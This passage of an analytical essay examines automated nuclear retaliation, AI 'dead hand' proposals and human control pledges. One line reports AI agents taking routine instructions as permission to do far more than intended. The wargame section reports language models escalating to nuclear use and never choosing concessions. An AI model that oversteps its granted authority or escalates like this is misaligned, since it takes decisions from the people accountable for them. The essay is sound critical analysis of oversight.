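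No released document shows an American commander using his predelegated authority or trying to. This suggests the officers were disciplined in peacetime, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would have judged a real loss of contact during a war, because the conditions for using the authority apparently never arose.

### Stopping a war after the leaders are dead

A mistaken strike would have been worse if nobody could then stop the war, and the measures that made retaliation more certain also made a war harder to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five commanders can each order a strike, and that each has a 70 percent chance of receiving any given message and acting on it. An order to attack succeeds if at least one commander acts on it, which happens 99.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.3⁵). A ceasefire succeeds only if all five do, which happens 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). Adding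 a sixth commander would make retaliation slightly more certain but cut the chance of a ceasefire to 12 percent.

A survivor who wanted to stop the war would also have had to convince the enemy that he spoke for his country. Two successors might each have claimed to do so, or a commander might have had authority to retaliate but not to negotiate. The only channel built for such a conversation was the direct teleprinter link opened in 1963. It ran between Washington and Moscow, so a decapitation strike would probably have destroyed it.

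A submarine that missed the first order might surface days later and receive a confusing mix of attack orders and ceasefire messages. Its crew would need a way to verify an order to stop as reliably as an order to fire, because otherwise an enemy could keep them from firing by forging a ceasefire message.

Survivors would also have needed to know whether the other side had stopped. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed describes two kinds of warning equipment, one that works until an enemy destroys it and one meant to last through every phase of a war. Hayes expects the second kind to deliver information more slowly and less often. Survivors could then mistake a pause in enemy launches for a gap in the data, or a late report of an old explosion for a broken ceasefire.

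### Luck or good design?

None of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion, but experts disagree about how much of that was due to the safeguards. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan compared two theories. The first is that an organisation can run a dangerous technology safely if it trains its people well, installs backups and learns from its errors. The second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually when a system's parts can interact in unexpected ways and leave operators little time to respond. The American safety record appeared excellent, but Sagan found a series of close calls in the archives, and he thought the second theory explained them better.

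Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has worked on the safety of complex systems for some 40 years, takes a more favourable view. She wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) that the few false alarms in nuclear command systems over 50 years had caused no loss, mostly because engineers had designed the systems very conservatively.

The false alert of June 1980 supports her. Displays in Omaha and at the Pentagon showed Soviet missiles on their way, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. According to Borning (1987), the duty officers doubted the displays because NORAD had no sign of an attack, the numbers displayed followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different information. The officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. They had independent sources to compare, which the officers in Omaha had lacked in 1961.

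The incidents are better judged by how many independent checks remained when the danger ended than by whether a safeguard failed. In the same incident, Sagan can point to the safeguard that failed and the Pentagon to the next one, which held. The Pentagon's argument is strongest for November 1961, when several checks remained, including the bombers' need for a second order and the president's decision. At Thule, the remaining protection was the design of the bombs and where the aircraft happened to crash. Sagan's argument is strongest for the submarine B-59, where the remaining protection may have been one man's judgement.

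The absence of an accidental nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Forty years without one make a yearly risk much above 7 percent unlikely, because a country facing a 7 percent risk would have only about a one in 18 chance of getting through 40 years. But at a yearly risk of 1 percent, which would still be intolerable for nuclear war, the chance would be two in three. The record therefore does not show whether the yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in a million.

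Leveson's defence of the old systems also depends on how engineers built them. She worried that the temptation to use new, untrustworthy techniques in future command systems would be "too great to resist".

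## Whether an AI should be able to order retaliation

The Soviet high command rejected a fully automatic Perimeter because it feared an accident. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published in August 2019, the American nuclear deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed going further than the Soviet marshals had. They argued that the United States might need a command system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose the response and direct the forces without waiting for the president.

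Their reason was lack of time. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at around five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, sooner than even a submarine's ballistic missile. A stealthy cruise missile flying low on a winding route might evade radar altogether. If detecting the attack, deciding and sending the order take longer than the missile's flight, the president cannot respond in time, and an enemy who knows this has more reason to attack.

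Under the proposal, the president would decide ahead of time how to answer each kind of attack, and the AI would identify which kind had occurred. Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build mobile missiles and accept being hit first, strike first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or station missiles near its rivals until they agreed to negotiate. They saw drawbacks in all three and conceded that AI was "no panacea" either.

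Unlike Perimeter, this system could order retaliation before any explosion, while missiles were still in flight. That would be launch on warning by machine, so Odom's doubts about the warning sensors apply in full. It is easier to defend a more cautious design that would act only after nuclear explosions on American soil, and only when it could reach nobody with the right to give the order. Without the machine, there might then be no decision at all, so it would not be taking one away from a president.

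### The 2024 version

Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, restated the idea as a system with two modes:

1. After the election, in peacetime, the president goes through possible first strikes with advisers and chooses a response to each.
2. Staff enter these choices into the system.
3. In manual mode, the system processes warning data faster and shows the president the response closest to the earlier choice. The president still decides.
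4. In a crisis, the president can switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary.
5. In automatic mode, the system detects incoming weapons, finds the scenario that fits best and authorizes the response itself.

They oppose using a general AI and want narrow tools for separate tasks, such as recognising a missile launch by its heat. Several differently designed algorithms would do each task, and a person would step in if their results differed.

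The article is most persuasive about the president, who would have less than ten minutes to decide, perhaps while hurrying to a bunker or an aircraft. Presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises, so they would also be making this decision for the first time. Almost anyone would choose more wisely over several days in peacetime. This supports rehearsal and manual mode, but it gives no reason to let the machine send the order.

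The United States has already tried deciding in advance how to retaliate, and its instructions were poor. Until October 1968, the Furtherance instructions called for an all-out attack on China even if only the Soviet Union was to blame. A general might have balked at destroying a country that had done nothing, but a machine in automatic mode would have carried out the attack.

The rule about disagreement leaves the hardest cases to people after the algorithms have used some of the six minutes. If the leaders are already dead, there may be nobody to decide.

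### Too many key-holders, or too few

Another argument for automation, besides speed, concerns who holds the power to launch. Giving that power to many people raises the risk that one of them goes rogue, while giving it to a few makes them frighteningly powerful and tempts an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing them. Automation seems to avoid both dangers, because a government can spread machines over many sites without having to trust whoever is on duty at each. But it adds the risk of an accidental launch.

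The argument for letting an AI order retaliation is stronger than it first looks. Ten copies of the same program would be as likely to survive an attack as ten human key-holders in the same places. But they would not multiply the risk of bad judgement as ten people would, because copies given the same data would all make the same decision, right or wrong.

That sameness also removes a safeguard, because copies of a program cannot correct each other the way two officers who must agree can. Rogue individuals would also remain a danger, since an engineer who maintains the software, or an intruder who alters it, could corrupt every copy at once, which no single general could do to his colleagues.

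### Do submarines already solve the problem?

Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Whither Skynet?* that the proposal answered a threat that hardly existed. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, whatever happens on land. He also disputed the claim that leaders would have too little time to respond. Over a long distance, Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning, although they would know less about where it would land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades.

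In *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, made the similar point that a country sure it can retaliate later can tolerate some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means a first has already landed. That is true, but launching American missiles sooner would not stop the incoming ones. It would keep the American missiles from being destroyed in their silos, and it might destroy weapons the enemy had held back.

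Submarines protect the weapons, but they don't ensure that an order to fire will reach them, and for years that depended on a few TACAMO aircraft. O'Brien proposed mobile command posts, duplicate equipment and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft. He also suggested a "letter of last resort", the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for submarine captains to open if the government seems to be gone. An American captain would need the unlock code along with the letter, and would still have to judge whether silence meant the government was gone. Even so, these measures would be a better answer than submarines alone, because they deal directly with the loss of the leadership and don't require a machine to decide that a war has begun.

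### Testing a system for a war that has never happened

Designers usually train an AI on many examples of what it has to recognise. No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to rely entirely on simulated data. Lowther and McGiffin had noted part of this problem in 2019, writing that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but can't practise nuclear war that way. In 2024 they replied that the existing warning system collects abundant data, which could train algorithms for separate tasks.

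Both sides are right about different tasks. Satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so an algorithm could learn from real cases what a launch looks like. But automatic mode depends on distinguishing a launch that begins a nuclear war from one that does not, and the algorithm has no real cases from which to learn that difference.

Testing is harder still. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives a false launch order less than once in a million hours, engineers would have to run it for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without a false order. Even that standard would allow a false launch every 114 years on average. Simulations could cover the hours much faster, but only for situations that somebody had thought of. The faults of November 1961 and June 1980 surprised the people who ran the warning systems.

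### False data, and mistakes nobody can take back

O'Brien argued that a nuclear command system would lack the reliable information that a Go program has about where the pieces are. Before a war, an enemy has good reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, even with conventional weapons, the sensors and networks that supply the data may be among the first things to fail. He admitted that people would struggle too, but saw no sign that a computer would do better.

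Lowther and McGiffin rely on the existing cross-check between satellites and radar, and on their rule that all the algorithms must agree. How well that rule prevents false alarms depends on whether the algorithms' mistakes are related. Suppose that each of three algorithms wrongly reports an attack in one out of every hundred unusual events. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in a million such events. If a tenth of each algorithm's mistakes come from data that would fool all three, they will be wrong together about once in a thousand. An enemy who forges data would be trying to fool all three at once.

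The agreement rule also gives an enemy another way to attack. Because any disagreement sends the question back to people, he can stop the machine from responding by misleading just one algorithm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a hacker might weaken a country's ability to retaliate, or try to start a war between two of his enemies.

People have sometimes caught such errors. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. An algorithm might have reached the same conclusion, but nobody can be confident that it would have, and a missile launched by mistake cannot be recalled.

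Keeping a person in charge does not fully restore this protection, because people tend to trust machines too readily, a habit known as automation bias. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automatic warning of an engine fire without other evidence. In the simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards they reported seeing other evidence that was never there. Horowitz worried that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment". Manual mode is vulnerable to the same problem, because a frightened president with a few minutes left would see a recommendation that matched his own earlier choice.

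O'Brien's final objection is that a computer cannot be held responsible for what it does. The 2024 version partly addresses this, since the president would have chosen the responses and switched the system on. But the president would not have judged whether the attack was real, and the worst mistake would be to get that judgment wrong.

### Would a rival believe in it, or fear it?

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, but Lowther and McGiffin would have the president announce the switch to automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz give three reasons a rival might doubt the announcement. Leaders dislike giving up control of nuclear decisions. A government would not show anyone the source code, in case an enemy found a weakness in it. And if an automatic system brings advantages, a government can try to get them by pretending to have one.

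The claim to have such a machine would be more believable if a leader made it publicly, because he would be staking his reputation on it. Spies or intercepted messages might confirm it. A ruler known to distrust his own generals would also be easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a reasonable chance that the machine is real may be enough to make a rival cautious.

The announcement may also frighten a rival leader, and fear does not always lead to caution. If he believed it, he would know that a fault in American software could now destroy his country. He might attack the sensors or the software, or build an automatic system of his own. If two such systems faced each other in a crisis, each with a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake, the chance of an accidental war would be about 2 percent. Once one system fired, the other would detect real missiles and retaliate as designed,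 making the war worse.

### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin wanted to deter an attack on the United States, but Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government could use the same technology to get its way in a war it had started. A threat against a nuclear-armed country is normally hard to make credible, because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. A leader who has handed the decision to a computer can claim that his own reluctance no longer matters.

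To see whether such a threat would work, they surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people controlled the weapons, while others read that a computer would launch them automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

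Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down, even though, on average, they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

The public result is fairly solid. The parliamentary one is not, because if the survey divided just over 100 politicians into two equal groups, chance alone would produce a gap of nine points or more about a third of the time. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of what a cabinet would do if an ally were under attack. The experiment still shows that automation could tempt an aggressor as well as a country afraid of losing its leaders in an attack.

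The two uses differ in their trigger. A system that fires after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership threatens only a country that has already attacked, while one that fires when foreign troops cross a border is a tool of conquest. Both could use the same hardware, so outsiders would find it very hard to tell which one a government had built.

### What AI would add to Perimeter's fixed rules

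Engineers could list every case a simple automatic device would face. Lowther and McGiffin describe one on early B-52s that was meant to detonate the bombs if enemy defences had disabled the crew and the aircraft fell below a set height. Perimeter's conditions were more complicated, but four kinds of sensor and one link to the General Staff, each giving a yes or no, produce only 32 combinations. A committee could examine each one and decide what should happen.

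Fixed rules fail when something happens that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The best reason for wanting AI instead is that it could consider evidence nobody had thought to include in the rules. If the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 had set off a nuclear explosion and silenced the radar there, a simple rule would have counted two signs of attack. A more capable system could have considered that the crew had reported a fire, that there was only one explosion, and that Soviet forces were doing nothing unusual.

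An AI that is not limited to fixed rules is also less predictable. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that people may not understand how a complex machine-learning system reaches its decisions, whereas they could understand hard-coded rules like Perimeter's. Designers cannot say beforehand what the right response to an unforeseen case is, so they cannot check that the system will give it. A rival cannot work out what would trigger the system, and a deterrent works badly if the other side does not know what to avoid.

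Lowther and McGiffin say their system would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president has already chosen the responses. But in automatic mode the system must find the scenario "closest" to what is happening. Suppose the president has chosen one response to a large Russian attack on the missile silos and another to a single North Korean missile. Three missiles then rise from a part of the Pacific where any of several countries might have a submarine. The rule for determining which scenario is closer would also determine which country the United States attacks.

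Those who receive an advance permission can also interpret it more broadly than its author meant, as may have happened with Eisenhower's by the time it reached a major in Korea. In 2026, developers reported cases of AI agents taking routine instructions as permission to do much more than anyone intended.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

A language model is the kind of AI that could weigh unforeseen evidence, because it can read almost anything and reason about it in words. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known test of such models in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play games against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

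On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither player saw the other's choice before making its own. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told.

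At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The rates for the individual models were lower:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, through the accident rule |

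King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for signalling, a milder step that means alerts and threats. Both sides signalled in 95 percent of the games. Each percentage represents 20 games out of 21.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear step, which could be just an alert or a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

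The most relevant result for a dead hand is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, a model that looked safe in one setting behaved very differently in another, and a system built to answer an attack within six minutes would always have a deadline.

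These were games with winners and losers, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Accidents, which could only increase the violence, occurred in 86 percent of the games. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that his scenarios are deliberately artificial. Newer models have since replaced all three that played.

### Later tests, and what a game can show

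No exact rerun with newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest study, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), had a different result. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

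League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the cause is the goals the game sets. If they are right, a sentence in a dead hand's instructions could matter more than the choice of model.

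*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested eight models on single decisions. It used 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected some 380,000 multiple-choice answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. With threats included, the share ranged from 8 to 23 percent.

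That seems to contradict Payne's results, but a small risk per decision adds up over a long game. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Repetition could therefore account for about half of Payne's 95 percent, and the pressure of the game probably explains much of the rest. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most often ended in stalemate or bargaining.

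The inconsistency of the models' answers is more worrying than their average if an AI might order retaliation. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

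Models' answers also changed with details that should not matter, such as the language they reasoned in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models nine rounds of a fixed crisis and asked them for the tenth move. Only the models' side had nuclear weapons, so the enemy could not retaliate. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

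These results don't show that people would do better, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players on their scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Matlin (2026) rightly argues in *Position* that a wargame can expose a model's failures, but that playing well doesn't prove the model is safe for real decisions.

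The experiments also didn't test whether a model could do a dead hand's job. In Payne's games, there was no doubt that the crisis was real or that the players were in charge. A machine replacing dead leaders would have to determine from silent communication lines and a few sensor readings whether an attack had happened. Researchers could test this by mixing disguised versions of real false alarms, such as those of 1961 and 1980, with invented attacks that look much the same. They would have to change the details of the false alarms thoroughly, because the models' training data probably includes accounts of how they ended.

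## Narrower jobs for AI, and the limits governments have set

Military planners mostly want AI for jobs other than ordering retaliation. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes the statement and notes that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the most critical points of its nuclear command system.

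How much AI the nuclear command system already contains depends on the definition of AI. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the defence consultant Sarah Mineiro said that AI tools already ran through almost all of it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote eight months later in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) suggests why they differ. The United States uses "classic AI", meaning software that follows rules people wrote, to combine early-warning data, and is probably still exploring systems that learn from examples.

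Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it was still bringing AI into the cyber defence of nuclear command.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Computers have filtered warning data since the first missile-warning radars, which automatically picked out possible missiles from clutter. From the 1970s, satellites did the same with the heat of rocket exhausts. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present system as semi-automated and expects AI to change how it processes, checks and presents information. A system that learns from examples might be better at recognising space debris or reflected sunlight, two known sources of false alarms.

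Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, goes further in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He suggests that AI could compare a possible attack with records of earlier launches and add intelligence on the enemy's readiness and submarine patrols. He thinks the risk of a false alarm would be modest compared with today's. Readiness data would help with one weakness of fixed rules, which treat a quiet day and a crisis alike. But countries also raise their readiness out of fear, and software could mistake that for preparation to strike.

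Specialists disagree about how dangerous it is to use AI for early warning. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop counted it among the lower-risk uses, but those at its 2026 roundtable warned that using AI to combine warning data could make an error more likely. The 2025 group was thinking of rule-based software and grew more worried when it discussed generative AI, which produces text and images.

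Paul Scharre, Mineiro's opponent in the CSIS debate, offered a useful test: whether the designers have real examples to learn from. He would let AI look for mobile missile launchers because designers have plenty of pictures of them. He called predicting a surprise attack "a terrible application" because the data do not exist.

Telling an attack from a fault meets half of that test, because engineers could train software on thousands of real faults in communication lines but have no record of a nuclear attack. The software could therefore give good evidence that a silence matched a known fault. Finding no match would be much weaker evidence of an attack, since the fault might be a new one. The safest design would use the software only to calm alarms, never to raise them. In November 1961, a program with an accurate map of the telephone network could have shown the officers in Omaha that all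 their dead lines ran through the same point.

An enemy who knew about such a program might try to make an attack look like a familiar fault, so the explosion sensors would have to stay outside the program's control. Even a spotless peacetime record would be little evidence that the program would recognize a real attack. People would recognize a false alarm within the hour, when no missiles landed, but they wouldn't discover that the software had wrongly dismissed a real attack until the war.

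### Finding a route through a damaged network

In Baran's simulations, stations found surviving routes using only a counter on each message, so AI would have to improve on that. It might detect jamming early and move traffic from a satellite to shortwave radio before the link failed. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is developing software that defends networks without waiting for an operator. Hays thinks such tools could reroute messages and repair links faster than people could.

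Better routing would help little with the launch order itself, because a commander can already send it on every working channel at once. It would help more with the bulky traffic that comes before an order, such as warning data, damage reports and the conference between a leader and advisers.

A rerouted network could also leave out the wrong person. Hays rates this a medium risk and calls the result a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority. If software dropped the president's bunker from the network because its link was unreliable, a general with predelegated authority might conclude that he could use that authority, even though the president was alive and trying to call.

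Designers can limit the damage by keeping the codes that authenticate orders away from the routing software. A faulty router could then delay or lose an order, but it could not forge one. On two-way links, the sender would soon notice a lost message because no acknowledgement would come back. A submerged submarine does not answer, so a failure to reach it could go unnoticed.

Routing is the easiest of these jobs to test. In an exercise, engineers can switch off half the stations, which is close to what an attack would do, and count the messages that still arrive. They should also record which people lost contact and for how long, because a network could deliver 99 percent of its messages and still cut off the president.

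### Advising whoever is left

A general in an airborne command post after an attack would have a small staff and very little information. Hays suggests that AI could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate quickly what each side had left. Long describes software that would detect a missile failing at launch, find a replacement to hit the same target and identify which target the replacement would leave uncovered. He places this near the risky end of the range because the software would be redesigning the attack while it was under way.

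Long also shows how easily a reference book could become an adviser. American presidents already have a binder of nuclear options, known as the Black Book. An aide could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to other databases. The tablet could then offer information the president seemed to want but had not requested, and finally recommend a course of action, with arguments for and against. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

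Mineiro and Scharre debated this kind of help on 24 January 2025. The motion was that the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in its nuclear command systems. Mineiro, who supported the motion, would have allowed AI almost everywhere except in releasing weapons automatically. She argued mainly that if machines sort the data and work out the flight paths faster, the person deciding has longer to think. She also wanted AI for war games, planning and exercises, but not for drafting the response to an attack.

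Scharre replied that a person can be in the loop without being in control. In 2003 American crews were nominally in charge of the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft, but according to Scharre they did not understand what the automation was doing. He feared that a nuclear system could appear reliable through years of peace, win its users' trust and then fail in its first real crisis. Even if the system's advice were correct, a leader might use up the time it saved deciding whether to believe it.

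He also said that AI could not adapt to new situations. Progress since then has weakened that claim, but there are still no real cases on which to test an AI adviser. Mineiro's argument about time holds only if nobody uses the minutes a machine saves to demand an earlier decision. Some participants in the 2025 workshop expected faster analysis to lead to such demands. Others noted that a government can gain time without AI, for instance by no longer planning to launch before enemy warheads arrive.

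The two speakers disagreed less than the motion suggested. Both wanted machines to do well-defined tasks with plenty of data, and neither wanted a machine to order a launch. Mineiro said the person who decides should be accountable for the result. When the moderator then asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had supplied some of the information, Mineiro said no.

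### How advice can settle a decision that a person makes

Shanahan worries more about false confidence in the information leaders receive than about automatic launch, which he thinks is fairly easy to forbid. Software that ranks reports determines what a commander reads first, and in a ten-minute crisis that may be all he reads. Software that lists options can also leave one out. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns of commanders choosing from algorithm-generated lists that neglect creative solutions. Those solutions might include waiting for better evidence or telephoning the enemy.

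AI's influence on nuclear decisions may begin far from any nuclear headquarters. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's army. The summary could then go into an assessment, and the assessment into a briefing that persuades a president that the enemy is preparing for war. The people in the room might not know that AI played a part. Shanahan wants officials to disclose every use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

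Such hidden use can also make one mistake look like two pieces of evidence. If the same model helped write the intelligence briefing and interpret the warning data, both would tend to be wrong at the same time. A commander who saw them agree could be misled as badly as the officers in Omaha were in 1961.

A more accurate warning system can even lead to worse decisions if officers trust it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system produces 100 false alarms over its lifetime, and wary officers reject 90 and accept 10. A new system produces only 50, but officers trust it more and reject only half, so they accept 25. Testing the system alone would show that false alarms had halved, but not that officers were making 2.5 times as many wrong decisions.

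This is why the 2026 roundtable recommended testing the whole team of people and software. Hays proposes running several independently built systems and showing commanders where the systems disagree. Having an officer write down a judgement before seeing the machine's might also help, although it would use up some of the time the machine was supposed to save. Without such a record, the failure would be hard to detect afterwards, because the log would show only that an officer had considered the evidence and made a decision.

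### Units that keep going after losing contact

Some non-nuclear weapons can already keep operating after an enemy cuts their communications. By 2025, Ukraine and Russia were both using drones that could follow a target by camera after jamming broke the radio connection to the operator. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airbases with small drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. According to the service, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes to their targets.

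This experience shows that a machine can finish a task without a link. It says little about what a missile submarine should do when it hears nothing, for several reasons:

- **The order.** The drone's operator has already decided to attack. A submarine on patrol usually has no such order, so its crew would have to work out from the silence whether anyone wanted them to fire.
- **The age of the information.** A drone acts on a decision that is minutes or hours old. A submarine may be out of contact for days, during which a war could start and end.
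- **The cost of a mistake.** Scharre's general advice is to limit what an automated weapon can do if it fails, by restricting its range, its explosive power or the number of weapons. A single missile submarine can destroy dozens of cities.
- **The chance to learn.** Armies have flown huge numbers of drones and can correct their software after each failure. Nobody can do that with nuclear retaliation.

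Drones and nuclear forces also need opposite defaults for when they lose contact with their commanders. Continuing the mission makes a drone resistant to jamming, which is the purpose of the design. The same default would make a nuclear force fail-deadly.

AI could still help the crew of a cut-off submarine by searching many channels for a weak signal, reconstructing a damaged message or warning them that a newer order had replaced an older one. The existing codes would still determine whether an order was valid. If the software failed, the boat would most likely miss a message or waste time on a false one, and neither mistake would cause a launch.

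Drones that can fly through jamming may matter more to nuclear command as a threat than as a tool. Ukraine's drone attack in June 2025 hit Russian aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons might hit nuclear bases or command posts during a conventional war and provoke a nuclear response.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France set out their position in a 2022 paper to the United Nations, which Shanahan quotes. The US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which Hays quotes, added a statement of policy in section 1638. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first such statement that included China. A year later the General Assembly passed the resolution published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The main commitments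 read as follows:

| Commitment | Operative words | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Statement of policy that does not mention AI |
| Biden and Xi, 16 November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not binding |
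| US defence act, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Policy statement in US law, which Congress can amend |
| US Strategic Command, March 2025 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | National policy, which a president can change |
| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained" | Not binding |

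Strategic Command's statement repeated a policy from the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review. Cotton made the statement two months after Donald Trump returned to office, so the policy survived the change of president. The State Department had less success spreading it to other governments. Its draft declaration on the military use of AI asked them to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version left out nuclear weapons.

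The UN votes show how little the nuclear states want others to set the rules. A General Assembly committee approved the nuclear resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations recorded the final vote as 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

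The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control, so a vote against the resolution was not necessarily a vote against the principle. Russia's position is less clear, because by early 2025 it was the only one of the five major nuclear powers that had not made a political statement in favour of human control. Heather Williams, who moderated the CSIS debate, said that Russia had historically been reluctant to sign one. In their joint statement, China and the United States accepted human control but did not explain what it requires.

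In late 2026 these were still general promises. Kimball wrote in September that the "human in the loop" principle had no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable, and that the nuclear states had not held sustained talks on how to apply it. In November the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for agreements to turn the principle into working safeguards.

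### Would the pledges forbid a new Perimeter?

A country could build a modern version of Perimeter. In a crisis, its leader would authorize a bunker to retaliate. AI would then monitor the sensors and communication links, and report when it found that nuclear weapons had exploded and the leadership was gone. One duty officer would press a button, and the missiles would launch without any action by their crews.

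The Biden–Xi statement would probably allow this. A leader gave permission and an officer chose to act, so people controlled the decision at two points. A government could even try to defend a version with no officer by arguing that the leader made the decision when switching the system on. Lowther and McGiffin defend their automatic mode in much the same way.

The American policy is stricter because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. If software alone established that the leadership was dead, a critical action would have occurred without a human in the loop. The government could reply that an officer had reviewed the result. Whether that was true would depend on what the officer could see, since someone shown only a red light could not review the result.

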